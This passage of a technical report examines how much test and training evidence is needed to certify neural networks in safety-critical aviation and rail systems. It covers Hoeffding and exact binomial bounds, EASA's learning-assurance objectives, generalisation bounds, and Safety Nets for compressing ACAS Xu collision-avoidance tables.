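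Hoeffding's inequality holds whatever the true rate is, so it has to cover the worst case, a network that misses half the images. Results vary most there. An exact binomial calculation can use the fact that the rate is near 10%, where they vary much less. The table compares the two at 99.9% confidence for a network that misses 10% of its test images. (For the two-sided claim, the exact figure assumes a true rate of about 0.112.)

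| What the test has to show | Images by Hoeffding | Images by exact calculation |
|---|---|---|
| The true rate is within 0.012 of the measured rate, in either direction | 26,393 | about 7,500 |
| The true rate is at most 0.112 | 23,986 | about 6,500 |
| The true rate is at most 0.124 | 5,997 | about 1,750 |

Most of the 26,393 images are thus required only because the calculation is more cautious than the safety argument strictly needs. Pai concedes that the figure is pessimistic and suggests a normal approximation as an alternative.

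The smallest test, which allows at most 175 misses in 1,750 images, has a drawback for the developers: a network with a true miss rate of exactly 0.1 would pass only about half the time. A network with a true rate of 0.08 would almost always pass. If a network missed none, 53 independent images would be enough to show that its miss rate is below 0.124.

### Why the calculation does not cover training data

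Hoeffding's inequality requires the network to be fixed before the images are sampled. Pai suggests that the same procedure can also determine the size of the training set, but the printed formula does not support this, because training selects weights that do well on those images.

Inception scored perfectly on 50,000 randomly labelled pictures. Applied to that score, the inequality would give a 99.9% probability that the true error was at most 0.9%, but the true error was about 90%.

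Pai mentions a correction called the union bound but leaves it out of the formula. If the developers choose among N networks using the same images, the 2 inside the logarithm becomes 2N. Choosing among 20 trained networks on one set of validation data raises the number of images modestly, from 26,393 to 36,794. Training chooses among far more networks. A network with 1.2 million weights, each stored in 32 bits, has 2 to the power of 38.4 million possible settings, which puts the number of images needed at about 92 billion under the corrected formula. Pai's calculation is useful for a test requirement, with fresh images and a finished network, but a training requirement would need some other justification.

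### When the twelve images fail together

At ten images a second, a taxiing aircraft moves about 1.5 metres between images, so glare that hides the sign in one image probably hides it in the next. In the extreme case, where the network misses the sign in either all 12 images or none, a per-image miss rate of 0.1 means missing one sign in ten, which is 500 times the allowance.

Pai admits that the images are not independent but defends the formula. The binomial model only sets the requirements, and engineers must verify that the network meets them on realistic, correlated image sequences. Pai also argues that random failures lie between the best case, a network that is always right, and the worst case, a network that is consistently wrong. Any network verified to meet the requirements would then meet the allowed failure rate.

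Setting a requirement separately from verifying it is sound, but it protects less than Pai claims. A network can meet the per-image requirement and still fail the requirement on missed signs, even if the dependence between images is not extreme. Suppose a network misses 6% of images by day and 20% at night, the misses within any one approach are independent, and one approach in ten is at night. The average miss rate is 7.4%, well below the limit of 10%. But at night the system misses about 39 signs in 10,000, so over all approaches it misses about 4 in 10,000, twice the allowance. The average over all images doesn't show that the 12 images from a night approach are all taken in the dark.

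Engineers can avoid the assumption by testing whole approaches and counting missed signs, but this takes far more data. To show with 95% confidence that the system misses fewer than 2 signs in 10,000, they would have to test it on about 15,000 independent approaches without it missing a sign. For 99.9% confidence, they would need about 34,500 approaches, or 414,000 images. The per-image figure of 0.1 is still a sensible target for developers, who can check it early and with less data, but it is not enough as safety evidence without the missed-sign test.

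Approaches can also be related, for instance if a test crew films the same sign 50 times in one afternoon. *SafeRestore* (2026), a paper on restoring images for industrial inspection, illustrates how much evidence is lost when related images have to stay in the same part of a split. One of its data sets has 399 images of only 50 items. Splitting it by item left 13 positive cases for the final check. Even with no errors among those 13, the exact upper confidence bound on the error rate would have been 20.6%, above the permitted 15%.

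### Test images that match operation

Pai's calculation also needs test images that come from the conditions of use. Zhao, Banks and colleagues (2020), in *A Safety Framework for Critical Systems Utilising Deep Neural Networks*, express those conditions as a probability for each input. The generalisation error is then the sum of the probabilities of all the inputs that a network gets wrong:

R = Σ 1{f(x) ≠ y} × Op(x), summed over all inputs x

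The indicator 1{…} is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. Op(x) is the operational profile, the probability that input x occurs in use. The sum equals the probability of failure on demand, the measure behind the safety integrity levels that Fischer used. Pai proves the same equality for a network that gives yes-or-no answers.

A network's generalisation error therefore depends on where and how it is used. The network that misses 6% of images by day and 20% at night has an error of 7.4% where one approach in ten is at night. At an airport where half the approaches are at night, its error is 13%, above the limit of 12.4%, and the system misses about 20 signs in 10,000. Adding test images in the old proportions would only give a more precise estimate of the 7.4% error, which does not apply at this airport.

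Zhao and colleagues regard changes in the operational profile as a major challenge for any argument based on testing in the field. Pai's remedy is to describe carefully the operational design domain (the conditions in which the network is meant to work) and to limit how long the safety figures stay valid. Pai would also include unusual inputs, such as disturbed images, in that description, so the 0.124 would have to cover failures on ordinary and unusual images together.

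The definition of a demand also matters. Zhao and colleagues treat a single camera image as one demand, but for the pilot, the demand is the whole approach. They also report a belief among researchers that dependence between successive demands has a negligible effect when failures are rare. That belief gives little reassurance about the sign detector, where one image in ten may fail.

Zhao and colleagues also propose a way to use evidence from before the test. An assessor might have some confidence, based on how developers built and checked the network, that its failure probability is below 1 in 10,000. The method takes the most pessimistic set of beliefs compatible with that statement and updates it after each demand the network handles without failure. Greater initial confidence justifies a stronger claim after the same number of demands. This could reduce the thousands of approaches that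 testing alone requires, but only to the extent that the initial confidence is well founded. There is no established way to quantify that confidence for a neural network.

### Obstacle detection for freight trains

Researchers at the University of Bremen and the Technical University of Denmark faced a much stricter limit for freight trains that run at up to 120 km/h with nobody on board. Their obstacle detection system may wrongly report a clear track at most once in 10 million hours (Gleirscher, Haxthausen and Peleska, 2023, *Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System*). They judged that image recognition, with or without neural networks, would not achieve a miss rate below 2%.

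Their design therefore relies on redundancy. A module has two channels, each with its own camera. One uses a neural network and the other conventional image processing, and the module reports an obstacle if either channel does. The train carries three modules and brakes unless all three agree that the track is clear. If each channel misses 4% of obstacles, and if the misses are independent, then:

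- One module misses an obstacle with probability 0.04² = 0.0016.
- All three miss it with probability 0.0016³, or about 4 × 10⁻⁹.
- With two obstacles (or spells of degraded camera data) a day, this gives about 3.4 × 10⁻¹⁰ dangerous failures per hour, nearly 300 times better than the limit.

A single module would fail about 1.3 × 10⁻⁴ times per hour on these inputs. (The paper gives 6 × 10⁻⁵, which does not follow from these inputs.) As with the sign detector, multiplying failure probabilities allows a modest requirement on the network to meet a demanding one on the system, but only if the failures are independent. If all six channels missed the same 4% of obstacles, the train would fail about once in 300 hours.

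Separate cameras and different software make independence more plausible than for 12 successive images from one camera. Gleirscher and colleagues also propose a test for independence. They run both channels on the same images, use an algorithm to find the pixels essential to each answer, and apply a chi-squared test to see whether the two sets of pixels are related. If they are, the developers retrain the network or change its structure.

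This is more than Pai offers, but it tests whether the channels rely on different pixels rather than whether they fail independently. Two channels can rely on different pixels and still both overlook a dark object on dark gravel. Zhao and colleagues warn that a hard case can make both channels fail, and they call dividing a reliability target between such channels an open problem. A statistical test that finds no relation on thousands of images is also weak support for a joint failure probability of 4 in a billion.

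The 4% needs evidence of its own. Peleska, Brüning and colleagues (2023), in *A Stochastic Approach to Classification Error Estimates in Convolutional Neural Networks*, first calculate what plain sampling would take. To show with 99.9% confidence that the true miss rate is at most 0.001 above a measured 0.04, they need 367,702 independent obstacle images. (They use a normal approximation. Hoeffding's inequality would ask for about 3.5 million.)

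Their main objection to plain sampling is that nobody can show that the images are independent from the network's side. A tester may pick a cow, a car and a fallen tree because they look different to people, while the network processes all three in nearly the same way. Large parts of it might then go untested. Their alternative looks inside the network:

1. They group the training and validation images into classes. Two images belong together if one can be changed into the other step by step without altering the network's output.
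2. They mark the classes in which the network overlooks an obstacle.
3. They test the network on batches of random images, each large enough to hit every known class at least once.
4. They estimate the miss rate from the share of images that fall into the marked classes. They add an estimate for classes that no image has hit yet, and count all of those as misses.

Choosing the size of a batch is a version of the coupon collector's problem, which asks how many packets a person must buy to complete a set of cards. In a worked example, ten types of obstacle, with at most two on the track at a time, make 55 combinations. Each combination has three classes of misses and three of false alarms, which gives 330 classes of errors. Hitting every class takes 52,617 images on average, and in simulations 90,000 were always enough. With five such batches, or 450,000 images in all, a measured miss rate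 of 2% would have an upper confidence bound of about 2.1%.

These figures are fictitious because no public collection of real railway obstacles existed, so the example shows how many images the method needs but does not show that it works. With about as many images as plain sampling, the method would give some assurance that the test has exercised the whole network, but it would not make the images representative. If the collection contains few obstacles at night, both methods underestimate how often a train running at night would miss obstacles.

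### False alarms

Pai considers only scenes that contain a sign, so a program that answered "sign" to every image would meet all of the requirements. Pai says the requirements are too optimistic until they also cover false detections. A possible extension is a multinomial model, which allows for more than two outcomes per image.

Peleska and colleagues treat the freight train's false alarms as a matter of availability, because an unnecessary stop delays the train but isn't dangerous. They therefore estimate the false alarm rate without a confidence bound. A high rate could still make the design unusable. If each of the six channels raised a false alarm on 2% of clear images, independently of the others, the train would brake on about 11% of clear images.

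A false warning to a pilot is a minor safety matter, but Pai's fault tree counts it alongside a missed sign as a malfunction of the sign detector, so the two share the allowance of 2 in 10,000 taxi operations. At a miss rate of 0.1, missed signs account for a quarter of that allowance, which leaves 1.5 in 10,000 for false warnings. Suppose an aircraft taxis for ten minutes without a sign in view. The network processes 6,000 images, or 500 separate sets of 12, and any set with at least six false detections produces a false confirmation. By the binomial formula, the network could then falsely detect a sign in at most about 2.7% of images. In practice, false detections would come in runs, for example while a red advertisement stays in view, so the true limit would be lower.

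Raising the confirmation threshold from six detections to seven would cut the false confirmations by a factor of about 40 at that rate. It would also lower the highest acceptable miss rate from 0.124 to 0.083, so a network that only just met Pai's test requirement would no longer be good enough.

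## European aviation guidance: expected performance on each data set and a bound on the gap

Pai's requirements for the sign detector leave out the training data. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), which certifies aircraft in the EU, includes training data in Issue 02 of its concept paper on machine learning, from March 2024. EASA asks a company seeking approval for a system (the applicant) to state in advance how well the network should perform on the training, validation and test data. The applicant also has to give a bound on the gap between the network's training error and its error in operation. EASA does not set a figure for any of these.

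Issue 02 covers systems that assist people or work in a team with them, but excludes networks that continue to learn in service. It is not law, but EASA presents it as a first set of usable objectives that the agency can apply in individual certification projects until formal rules exist. Most objectives come with "anticipated means of compliance", which are suggested ways to meet them.

Much of the structure comes from two projects EASA ran with Daedalean, a Swiss company that develops flight control software. EASA described the report on the first, *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks* (CoDANN), as a major step towards "learning assurance", the evidence that developers trained and checked a network properly. Engineers traditionally draw the development of an aircraft system as a V, with requirements down the left side and the matching tests up the right. CoDANN turned the V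 into a W by adding steps for managing data, training the network and verifying the result. *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024) extended the work to the onboard computers that run the network.

### What the applicant has to provide

Six of EASA's objectives bear directly on training and test accuracy.

| Objective | What the applicant does | Data used |
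|---|---|---|
| LM-02 | States the expected performance on each data set and the acceptable bias and variance | None yet |
| LM-04 | Gives a generalisation bound | Depends on the type of bound |
| LM-07 | Balances bias against variance when choosing a family of models | Validation |
| LM-08 | Checks the bias and variance of the chosen network | Training |
| LM-09 | Measures performance and passes the result to the safety assessment | Test |
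| LM-14 | Checks the bound given under LM-04 | Test |

For the sign detector, an applicant might expect a recall of 95% on the training images, 93% on the validation images and 92% on the test images. These expectations work as requirements because, under objective LM-10, the applicant tests the trained network against the expectations it recorded under LM-02. A network that found only 90% of the signs in the training images would fall short of the training requirement, even if it found 92% of the signs in the test images.

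EASA leaves the applicant to define the acceptable levels, which generally depend on the use case. The test result goes to the safety assessment, where engineers can compare it with the allowed failure rate, although they need something like Pai's calculation to do so. The training figure has no comparable outside check, so an applicant could set it at 80%, meet it easily and comply. A sensible training figure would start from the unavoidable error of the task, as described earlier for the bearing network.

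Under LM-09, the applicant must also explain any difference between the metrics used for the test and those used for the bound. This matters when the cases of interest are rare. For example, a bound on the bearing network's overall error would barely limit how low its recall could be, since only one bearing in 100 was faulty.

The network on the aircraft may also differ from the one in the laboratory, because developers often remove weights or store them with fewer digits to fit the network on the on-board computer. EASA asks developers to assess how these changes affect performance, and Cima and colleagues call it a fundamental requirement that performance guarantees still hold for the network on the aircraft.

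### Retesting after a failure

If the test reveals a shortcoming, the developers may have to correct the data or change the training settings. EASA warns that such rework "may invalidate the test data set", in which case the applicant needs a new, independent one. How much less useful the original test set becomes depends on what the developers learned from it.

Suppose the sign detector finds 88% of the signs in the test images, and the developers see that most of the signs it missed were at dusk. They add dusk images to the training data, and the next network finds 93% of the signs in the same test images. Some of the improvement is real, but the developers fixed only the weaknesses that happened to show up in this sample, so 93% is probably too high an estimate for new images.

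The damage would be much smaller if an independent tester had told the developers only that the network had failed, because the next network could then depend on the test data only through that one fact. Allowing up to five such attempts would change Pai's calculation in the same way as choosing among five networks, raising the number of images from 26,393 to about 32,000. This correction no longer works once the developers have studied individual errors.

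Cima and colleagues also allow developers to evaluate several models on the test data, but only under careful control. For safety-related systems, EASA wants the test data to share no example with the training or validation data. An applicant who expects two rounds of rework could therefore collect three test sets at the start and keep two sealed.

### Bias and variance from training errors alone

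In statistics, bias and variance describe what would happen if developers trained the same kind of model many times on different samples of data. Bias is the difference between the average prediction and the truth. Variance measures how far the individual predictions scatter around their average. For squared errors,

expected error = bias² + variance + noise

Suppose the correct value is 10, and five networks trained on separate data sets predict 8, 9, 10, 11 and 12. The average is 10, so the bias is zero and the variance is 2. Five networks of a simpler kind all predict 7. Their variance is zero, but their bias is −3, which adds its square, 9, to the expected error.

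EASA uses bias and variance in roughly this sense for LM-07. The applicant looks for a family of models complex enough to keep bias low without making variance high, and estimates both from validation data or by resampling. But for LM-08, EASA defines bias as the mean of the "in-sample error" and variance as the statistical variance of that error. The in-sample error is the training error, so neither quantity depends on inputs outside the training set.

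A network that has memorised its training data makes no training errors, so its bias and variance under LM-08 are both zero, the best possible values. The Inception network that Zhang and colleagues trained on random labels would have zero bias and variance by this measure, with a test accuracy of 9.78%. Its variance by the textbook definition would be very high, because training it on a fresh set of random labels would have produced quite different answers.

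Even for a network that makes training errors, the variance may add no information. If each answer is either right or wrong and a share e of them is wrong, the mean error is e and the variance across the examples is e(1 − e), so the variance can be calculated from the mean. For example, a network with a 3% training error has a "bias" of 0.03 and a "variance" of 0.0291. The applicant could instead train the network several times and calculate how much the training error varies between runs. That would be a useful check of whether training is repeatable, but it would not detect overfitting. EASA's wording seems to permit either interpretation of variance.

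In practice, LM-08 works as a requirement on training performance. It can detect a network that has failed to learn its training data, and EASA also asks applicants to look for systematic errors on that data. Evidence against overfitting has to come from the validation data, the test data or the generalisation bound.

### The bound based on VC dimension

A generalisation bound consists of a tolerance ε for the gap and a small probability δ that the gap is larger anyway:

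P(G < ε) > 1 − δ

G is the generalisation gap, which EASA takes as an absolute value. The probability is over the random draw of the training data. If developers drew many training sets of the same size and trained a network on each, at most a fraction δ of the networks would be expected to have a gap of ε or more.

EASA illustrates this with a bound that uses the VC dimension, named after Vapnik and Chervonenkis, who published the underlying theory in 1971. The VC dimension of a family of classifiers is the size of the largest set of examples that the family can label in every possible way. For example, suppose each classifier draws a straight line across a sheet of paper and labels every point on one side "faulty". If three points are not in a row, lines can produce all eight possible labellings. No arrangement of four points allows all 16, so the VC dimension of this family is 3.

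For N training examples and a VC dimension of d, the formula is

G < √[(d × ln(2N/d) + ln(1/δ)) / N]

The bound tightens with more training data and loosens with a more flexible model family. For a small model with a VC dimension of 100 and a million training examples, the bound on the gap is about 3 percentage points at δ = 0.001, which an applicant could use. The next table gives the result for a VC dimension of one million.

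| Training examples | Largest gap allowed by the bound |
|---|---|
| 10 million | 0.55 |
| 100 million | 0.23 |
| 1 billion | 0.087 |
| 10 billion | 0.031 |
| 124 billion | 0.010 |

With ten million examples, a network that has 99% training accuracy is guaranteed a true accuracy of only about 44%. That is below the 50% expected from tossing a coin on a task with two equally common classes, and researchers call such a bound vacuous. The value of δ hardly matters here, because ln(1/δ) is about 7 while the other term in the numerator is about 3 million.

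A VC dimension of one million isn't unusually large either. Zhang and colleagues proved that a two-layer network with slightly more than two million weights can fit any labels on a million examples, so its VC dimension is at least one million.

The bound is loose because the theorem holds for every network in the family and every possible source of data, including one that attaches random labels to pictures. A family that can fit random labels contains networks with very large gaps, so a bound that covers them all cannot be small. EASA accepts that the values for large models are often too large without an unreasonable amount of training data, but it remains open to sharper bounds from applicants.

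### Tighter bounds

In the meantime, EASA suggests bounds from the testing phase. These do not depend on the network's complexity, because the network is fixed before testing. By the inequality that Pai used, about 34,500 independent test examples are enough to show with 99.9% confidence that the true error is at most one percentage point above the test error. Subtracting the known training error from this limit on the true error gives an upper limit on the gap. The VC bound needed 124 billion training examples for the same precision.

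EASA acknowledges that this approach requires a large test set in addition to the training set. An applicant who predicts the gap before the test can use the test data to check the prediction, which is the purpose of LM-14. But if the bound comes from the test data, the same data cannot check it independently, and LM-04 and LM-14 become a single measurement.

PAC-Bayes bounds ("PAC" stands for "probably approximately correct") use the training data but depend on what the network learned. Before seeing the data, the developers choose a probability distribution P over possible weights. Training leads to a second distribution Q, typically a small cloud around the trained weights. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL(Q‖P), measures how far Q has moved from P. Gorriz (2026), in *When Is Accuracy Evidence?*, uses this form for n training examples:

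R(Q) ≤ R̂(Q) + √[(KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√n/δ)) / (2n)]

R(Q) is the average true error of networks drawn at random from Q, and R̂(Q) is their average training error. With 50,000 examples and δ = 0.001, the bound on the gap between them is about 2.5 percentage points for a divergence of 50, 7 points for 500 and 22 points for 5,000. Fitting 50,000 random labels in ten classes would need a divergence of roughly 81,000 or more, because the true gap is about 90 points and the bound must be at least that large. The divergence, unlike the VC dimension, can therefore distinguish a network that has learned a pattern from one that has memorised noise.

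The guarantee is awkward for certification in two ways. It applies to a network drawn at random from Q, whereas an aircraft would carry one fixed network. Also, P must not depend on the training data, so developers who adjust P to improve the bound have to account for that choice.

Compression bounds rest on a similar idea. If developers can describe the trained network in b bits, using a code they fixed beforehand, it is one of a limited number of networks with such a short description. For right-or-wrong answers, a simple version is

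R ≤ training error + √[(b × ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / (2n)]

With 50,000 examples, the bound on the gap is about 8 percentage points for a description of 1,000 bits and 26 for one of 10,000 bits. The 1.2 million weights of Zhang's smallest network take up 38.4 million bits uncompressed, for which the formula gives a bound of more than 1,600 points. Since the gap cannot exceed 100 points, the bound is informative only if the network is drastically compressed.

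The bound can be tighter for language models, because they train on far more data. If a model compressed to 100 million bits and its training text counted as ten billion independent examples, the same formula would allow a gap of about 6 points. Wilson, whose polynomial example appeared earlier, cites non-vacuous bounds of this general type for language models with billions of weights. The actual derivations need extra steps, because neighbouring words are not independent and the usual measure of error has no upper limit. These bounds also apply to how well a model predicts further text of the same kind, not to whether its answers are correct. They are little help to an applicant with 50,000 images of runway signs.

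### What EASA's research project found

EASA expected its research project MLEAP to improve the suggestions for LM-04 and LM-14. Airbus Protect, the French testing laboratory LNE and the company Numalis carried out the work over two years. The MLEAP Consortium's *Machine Learning Application Approval* (2024) examined three applications, each with its own kind of target:

- Transcribing air traffic controllers' instructions, with a word error rate of 10%.
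- Detecting damage to aircraft in photographs, with 95% accuracy.
- Reproducing the lookup tables of ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for drones, with a complete fit.

The team first tried several generalisation bounds on miniature models with small data sets, then applied them to the aviation cases. For moderately sized networks, the bounds could be precise and added confidence that the behaviour seen on the test data would persist. For deep networks, the results were inconclusive. Network design also affected each bound differently, so the team could not apply conclusions about one method to another. Some measures based on the size of the weights were misleading because they correlated negatively with generalisation.

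This is roughly what the formulas predict, but it matters that the team tried them on aviation tasks. An applicant with a small network may be able to satisfy LM-04 from training data, but one with a deep image classifier probably has to rely on test data, regardless of what the objective was meant to encourage.

The MLEAP Consortium also doubted whether a single accuracy figure could serve as a target. For the damage detector, it asked what 95% accuracy means in practice and how the 5% of errors are distributed. Inspectors might accept the errors if they all involved small dents, but the same accuracy could be unacceptable if they all involved lightning strikes. The consortium recommends supplementing bounds with hypothesis tests, simulated scenarios and error analysis, because the bounds rest on assumptions about the quality of the data.

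### Evidence from cross-validation

One of the methods EASA suggests for estimating bias and variance is cross-validation on K pieces of the data, called folds. Averaging over ten folds looks like averaging over ten experiments, but any two of the ten training sets share most of their examples. Gorriz calculates how many independent folds the average is really worth if the generalisation gaps of any two folds have a correlation of ρ:

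effective folds = K / (1 + (K − 1)ρ)

The paper's abstract has K² in the numerator, which does not follow from the derivation. With ρ = 0.5, ten folds are equivalent to 1.8 independent folds and 20 folds to 1.9, and the equivalent number never exceeds two, however many folds are used.

Gorriz then argues that a measured accuracy is evidence only to the extent that it supports an upper limit on future error. Suppose a fixed classifier gets 60% of cases right in a two-class task with equally common classes. With 50 independent test cases, Hoeffding's inequality puts the 95% upper limit on its error at 57%, so the classifier could be worse than guessing. With 200 cases, the limit is just under 49%, which is some evidence that the classifier has learned something.

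The experiments compare cross-validation with "resubstitution", which trains on all the data, measures the error on the same data and adds a correction because that error tends to be too low. Gorriz trained linear classifiers on artificial data in which each class contained a main group and smaller subgroups, as might happen when patients with the same diagnosis have different forms of a disease. A large independent sample gave an accurate estimate of the true error, so Gorriz could check how often each upper limit was above the true error, and by how much.

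Cross-validation could increase the uncertainty when there were few examples relative to the number of subgroups and input features. If only three of 60 patients have a rare form of the disease and two of them fall into the same fold, the classifier tested on that fold trains on only one such patient. Corrected resubstitution trains on all three, and its upper limit could be both valid and closer to the true error. This advantage disappeared once the sample was large enough. Gorriz applied the same principle to combining data from several sources, choosing weights that minimise the upper limit rather than the measured error. This gives less weight to a source that looks accurate but is very uncertain.

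Training accuracy can be evidence about new cases if it is corrected properly, and in small samples it can even be the better starting point, but the correction is hard to get right. Gorriz calibrated the correction for one of the bounds on simulated experiments in which the true gap was known. With real data the gap is unknown, and Gorriz accepts that some outside information is necessary, such as an untouched audit set, but an applicant who has an audit set already has test data. The experiments also used simple linear classifiers with few inputs, and it is much easier to limit how far training accuracy overstates performance for these than for a deep network.

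### Certifying a substitute for the gap

In *Certification of Machine Learning Models via Directional Sharpness*, Tan, Gascón and colleagues (2026) start from the same problem as LM-04, which is that nobody can measure the gap directly. They also distrust test accuracy because a supplier may have trained the network badly or dishonestly. For example, a network with a backdoor behaves normally until its input contains a secret trigger, so its test accuracy can be excellent if the test images do not contain the trigger.

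Their substitute is based on sharpness, which describes how much the training loss (the quantity that training reduces) rises after small changes to the weights. For weights w and changes ε no larger than ρ, the usual definition is

sharpness = max [loss(w + ε) − loss(w)]

In many experiments, networks whose loss barely rises have generalised better than those whose loss rises steeply. But a single measurement can miss that a network sits in a small flat area surrounded by steep ones, or average away sharpness that affects only part of the data. Tan and colleagues therefore use a measure they call directional sharpness. They change the weights repeatedly, using small random batches of training data, and record the sharpness after every step. The values stay steady if the network lies in a wide flat region; otherwise, the changes eventually push it somewhere steep.

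They tested it on honestly trained networks and on networks with deliberate or accidental faults, including backdoors and overfitting. The measure correlated more strongly with generalisation than the best earlier sharpness measures did, and it flagged faulty networks that both test accuracy and ordinary sharpness missed. An auditor with access to the training data could calculate it four times faster than test accuracy.

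A supplier can use a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method, to prove a statement to outsiders who lack access to the data, without revealing the information behind it. Producing the proof for an image network called VGG-11 took about 89 minutes. Proving every step of the network's training over 150 passes through the data would have taken an estimated 118,671 hours.

The proof shows that the supplier calculated directional sharpness correctly for this network and training set, but not that the gap is small. Inferring a small gap from sharpness relies on correlations in the experiments, which may be weaker for other designs or kinds of data. Tan and colleagues also assume that the training data are authentic, so their method does not protect against a supplier who can forge the data set. A sharpness value would not satisfy LM-04, because it does not give a limit on errors in operation.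 It could still help an authority decide which networks to examine more closely, particularly when the authority cannot see the training data.

### Rules still in draft

EASA's formal rules are at an earlier stage than its concept papers. Its terms of reference, *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, base the rulemaking on Issue 02 and divide it into a general framework, generic means of compliance, and adaptations for particular areas of aviation. EASA started with the general framework, publishing Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07 on 10 November 2025. It describes the NPA as a set of detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the EU's AI Act.

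AINonline's *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation* (2025) reported that a second notice would follow in 2026. EASA's (2026) overview for a September 2026 conference of aviation authorities listed NPA 2025-07 among the agency's recent work but no second notice.

EASA published a proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper on 3 June 2026 and took comments until 12 August (EASA, 2026). It adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and systems that operate with a remote human or none. According to *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026), a paper on collision avoidance networks, the draft splits LM-04 into two objectives, one for a bound on the gap before the test and one for a bound afterwards. This would remove the confusion between predicting the gap and measuring it. The bound before the test would still be difficult to obtain for large networks, but the later one can be obtained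 with a large test set or, where the inputs are few enough, by checking every permitted input.

Industry is writing its own standard, called ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States. According to slides from August 2025, SAE International & EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), the first edition covers only networks that learn from labelled examples and stop learning before they enter service. The edition also excludes aviation's two most demanding development assurance levels, A and B, which apply where a failure could be catastrophic or hazardous. A sign detector whose failure is "minor" would be covered.

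The first ballot on the draft produced about 1,800 comments. The slides gave a publication target of June 2026, but EUROCAE's working group page, *Artificial Intelligence*, lists the standard as a draft with a target of 31 December 2026.

In its 2024 roadmap, the US Federal Aviation Administration prefers to work within existing certification rules, rely on industry standards and begin with low-risk uses. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), the final report of a three-year American research project, calls for new standards and certification processes specific to AI. It also examines in-flight monitoring with contingency plans. Such monitoring could limit the harm from a network's errors and so allow a less demanding test requirement for the network.

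The AI Act does not supply the missing figures either. Article 15 requires high-risk AI systems to achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy" and to perform consistently throughout their lifetime. Providers must declare the level of accuracy and the metrics in the instructions for use. The article does not define an appropriate level or mention a separate one for training data. For aircraft, the requirement takes effect through EASA's own rules, so the applicant would still propose the numbers and have to justify them to EASA.

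## Collision-avoidance networks: when every permitted input can be checked

A bound on the gap between training error and error in operation is hard to obtain because a network usually receives inputs that were not in its training data. But some networks have so few possible inputs that developers can train on all of them. The best-studied examples compress the tables used by ACAS X, a collision avoidance system for aircraft. The tables give the correct advice for every permitted input, so training accuracy is what matters, and a separate test set would only repeat part of the training data.

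### A table of advice

ACAS X is the intended successor to TCAS II, which warns airline pilots of nearby aircraft. The version for crewed aircraft, ACAS Xa, advises pilots to climb or descend. ACAS Xu, for uncrewed aircraft, can also advise turns. *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen, 2018) describes how ACAS Xu chooses a turn. Seven quantities describe an encounter: the distance to the other aircraft (the intruder), its bearing and heading, the speeds of both aircraft, the time until they lose vertical separation, and the previous advisory. Each quantity can take only certain values, which gives a grid of 120 million points. Before flight, an optimisation method, dynamic programming, calculates a score at every grid point for each of five advisories: "clear of conflict", or a weak or strong turn to the left or right. In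 flight, the computer picks the advisory with the best score.

The table holds 600 million scores and takes more than 2 GB, even after engineers reduced the original by a factor of 180. Julian and colleagues wanted to shrink it to less than 120 MB so that the system could run on older certified hardware. Size is the biggest problem for the tables that advise turns. Simpler compression was enough for an early version of the climb-and-descend tables. Bianco's *ACAS X Is Already in the Cockpit* reports that the US Federal Aviation Administration has approved a version of ACAS X.

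Julian and colleagues replaced the table of turns with 45 small networks that take up 2.4 MB in total. Training a network to minimise the average error in the scores worked badly, because a tiny error can swap the order of the two best advisories. Where the table's advice was to turn, the network matched it only 72–74% of the time. They then penalised errors more heavily if they made the best advisory look worse or another one look better, which raised the figure to 90–94%.

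Overall accuracy can hide such errors, as it did for the faulty bearings. *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (Boniol, Brunel and colleagues, 2026) compared five of the published networks with the ACAS Xu tables, point by point. The networks matched 92–99% of the "clear of conflict" points but only 57–70% of the points where the tables advise a turn. The study used five tables of about 90 million points each, so the networks were probably trained on an older, coarser version, which may explain part of the shortfall.

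### Safety Nets

A Safety Net keeps the network and stores the correct advice for every point it gets wrong. Developers build and use one in four steps:

1. They train the network on the whole table.
2. They run it on every grid point and compare its advice with the table's.
3. They store each point where the two differ, with the correct advisory, in a smaller lookup table.
4. In flight, the computer rounds the sensor readings to the nearest grid point. It uses the stored advisory if there is one and runs the network otherwise.

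Damour, De Grancey and colleagues introduced the idea in *Towards Certification of a Reduced Footprint ACAS-Xu System* (2021), though they checked regions between grid points rather than the points themselves. Their two best networks agreed with the table 95.4% and 95.8% of the time. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, by Christensen and colleagues at the German Aerospace Center, applies the four steps above to two simplified open-source systems: HCAS, which advises turns, and VCAS, which advises climbs and descents. Julian and Kochenderfer had released both systems in *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2019) because parts of ACAS X were not public.

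Christensen and colleagues used every grid point for training, validation and testing. Memorising the data is the whole task here, unlike in Zhang's experiments, where image classifiers memorised random labels without learning anything useful. Training stopped only after 1,000 passes through the data without improvement, or after 10,000 passes in total.

The study compared 120 designs and trained each five times. The designs had two to seven hidden layers, 25 to 200 units per layer, one of three activation functions (the rule that turns a unit's combined input into its output), and one of two training targets. Three to five layers of about 50 to 100 units worked best. ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero, did better than the other two activation functions, which are newer. Smaller networks that learned only which advisory was best left at most a tenth as many errors to store as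 those that learned the scores of all advisories.

| | HCAS | VCAS |
|---|---|---|
| Networks | 40 | 9 |
| Grid points per network | 53,792 | 4,053,465 |
| Hidden layers × units per layer | 3 × 100 | 5 × 100 |
| Average training accuracy | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Size of the networks | 3.22 MiB | 1.44 MiB |
| Size of the smaller lookup table | 1.54 MiB | 221.40 MiB |
| Total size | 4.76 MiB | 222.83 MiB |

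According to the paper's abstract, the networks represent "at least 97 %" of the data. This figure is an average that the final networks reached, not a minimum set beforehand. It is hard to compare with the earlier 95.4% and 95.8%, which came from different tables and from networks trained on the scores.

### From accuracy to a memory budget

The size of a Safety Net depends directly on training accuracy:

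total size = W + (1 − T) × N × b

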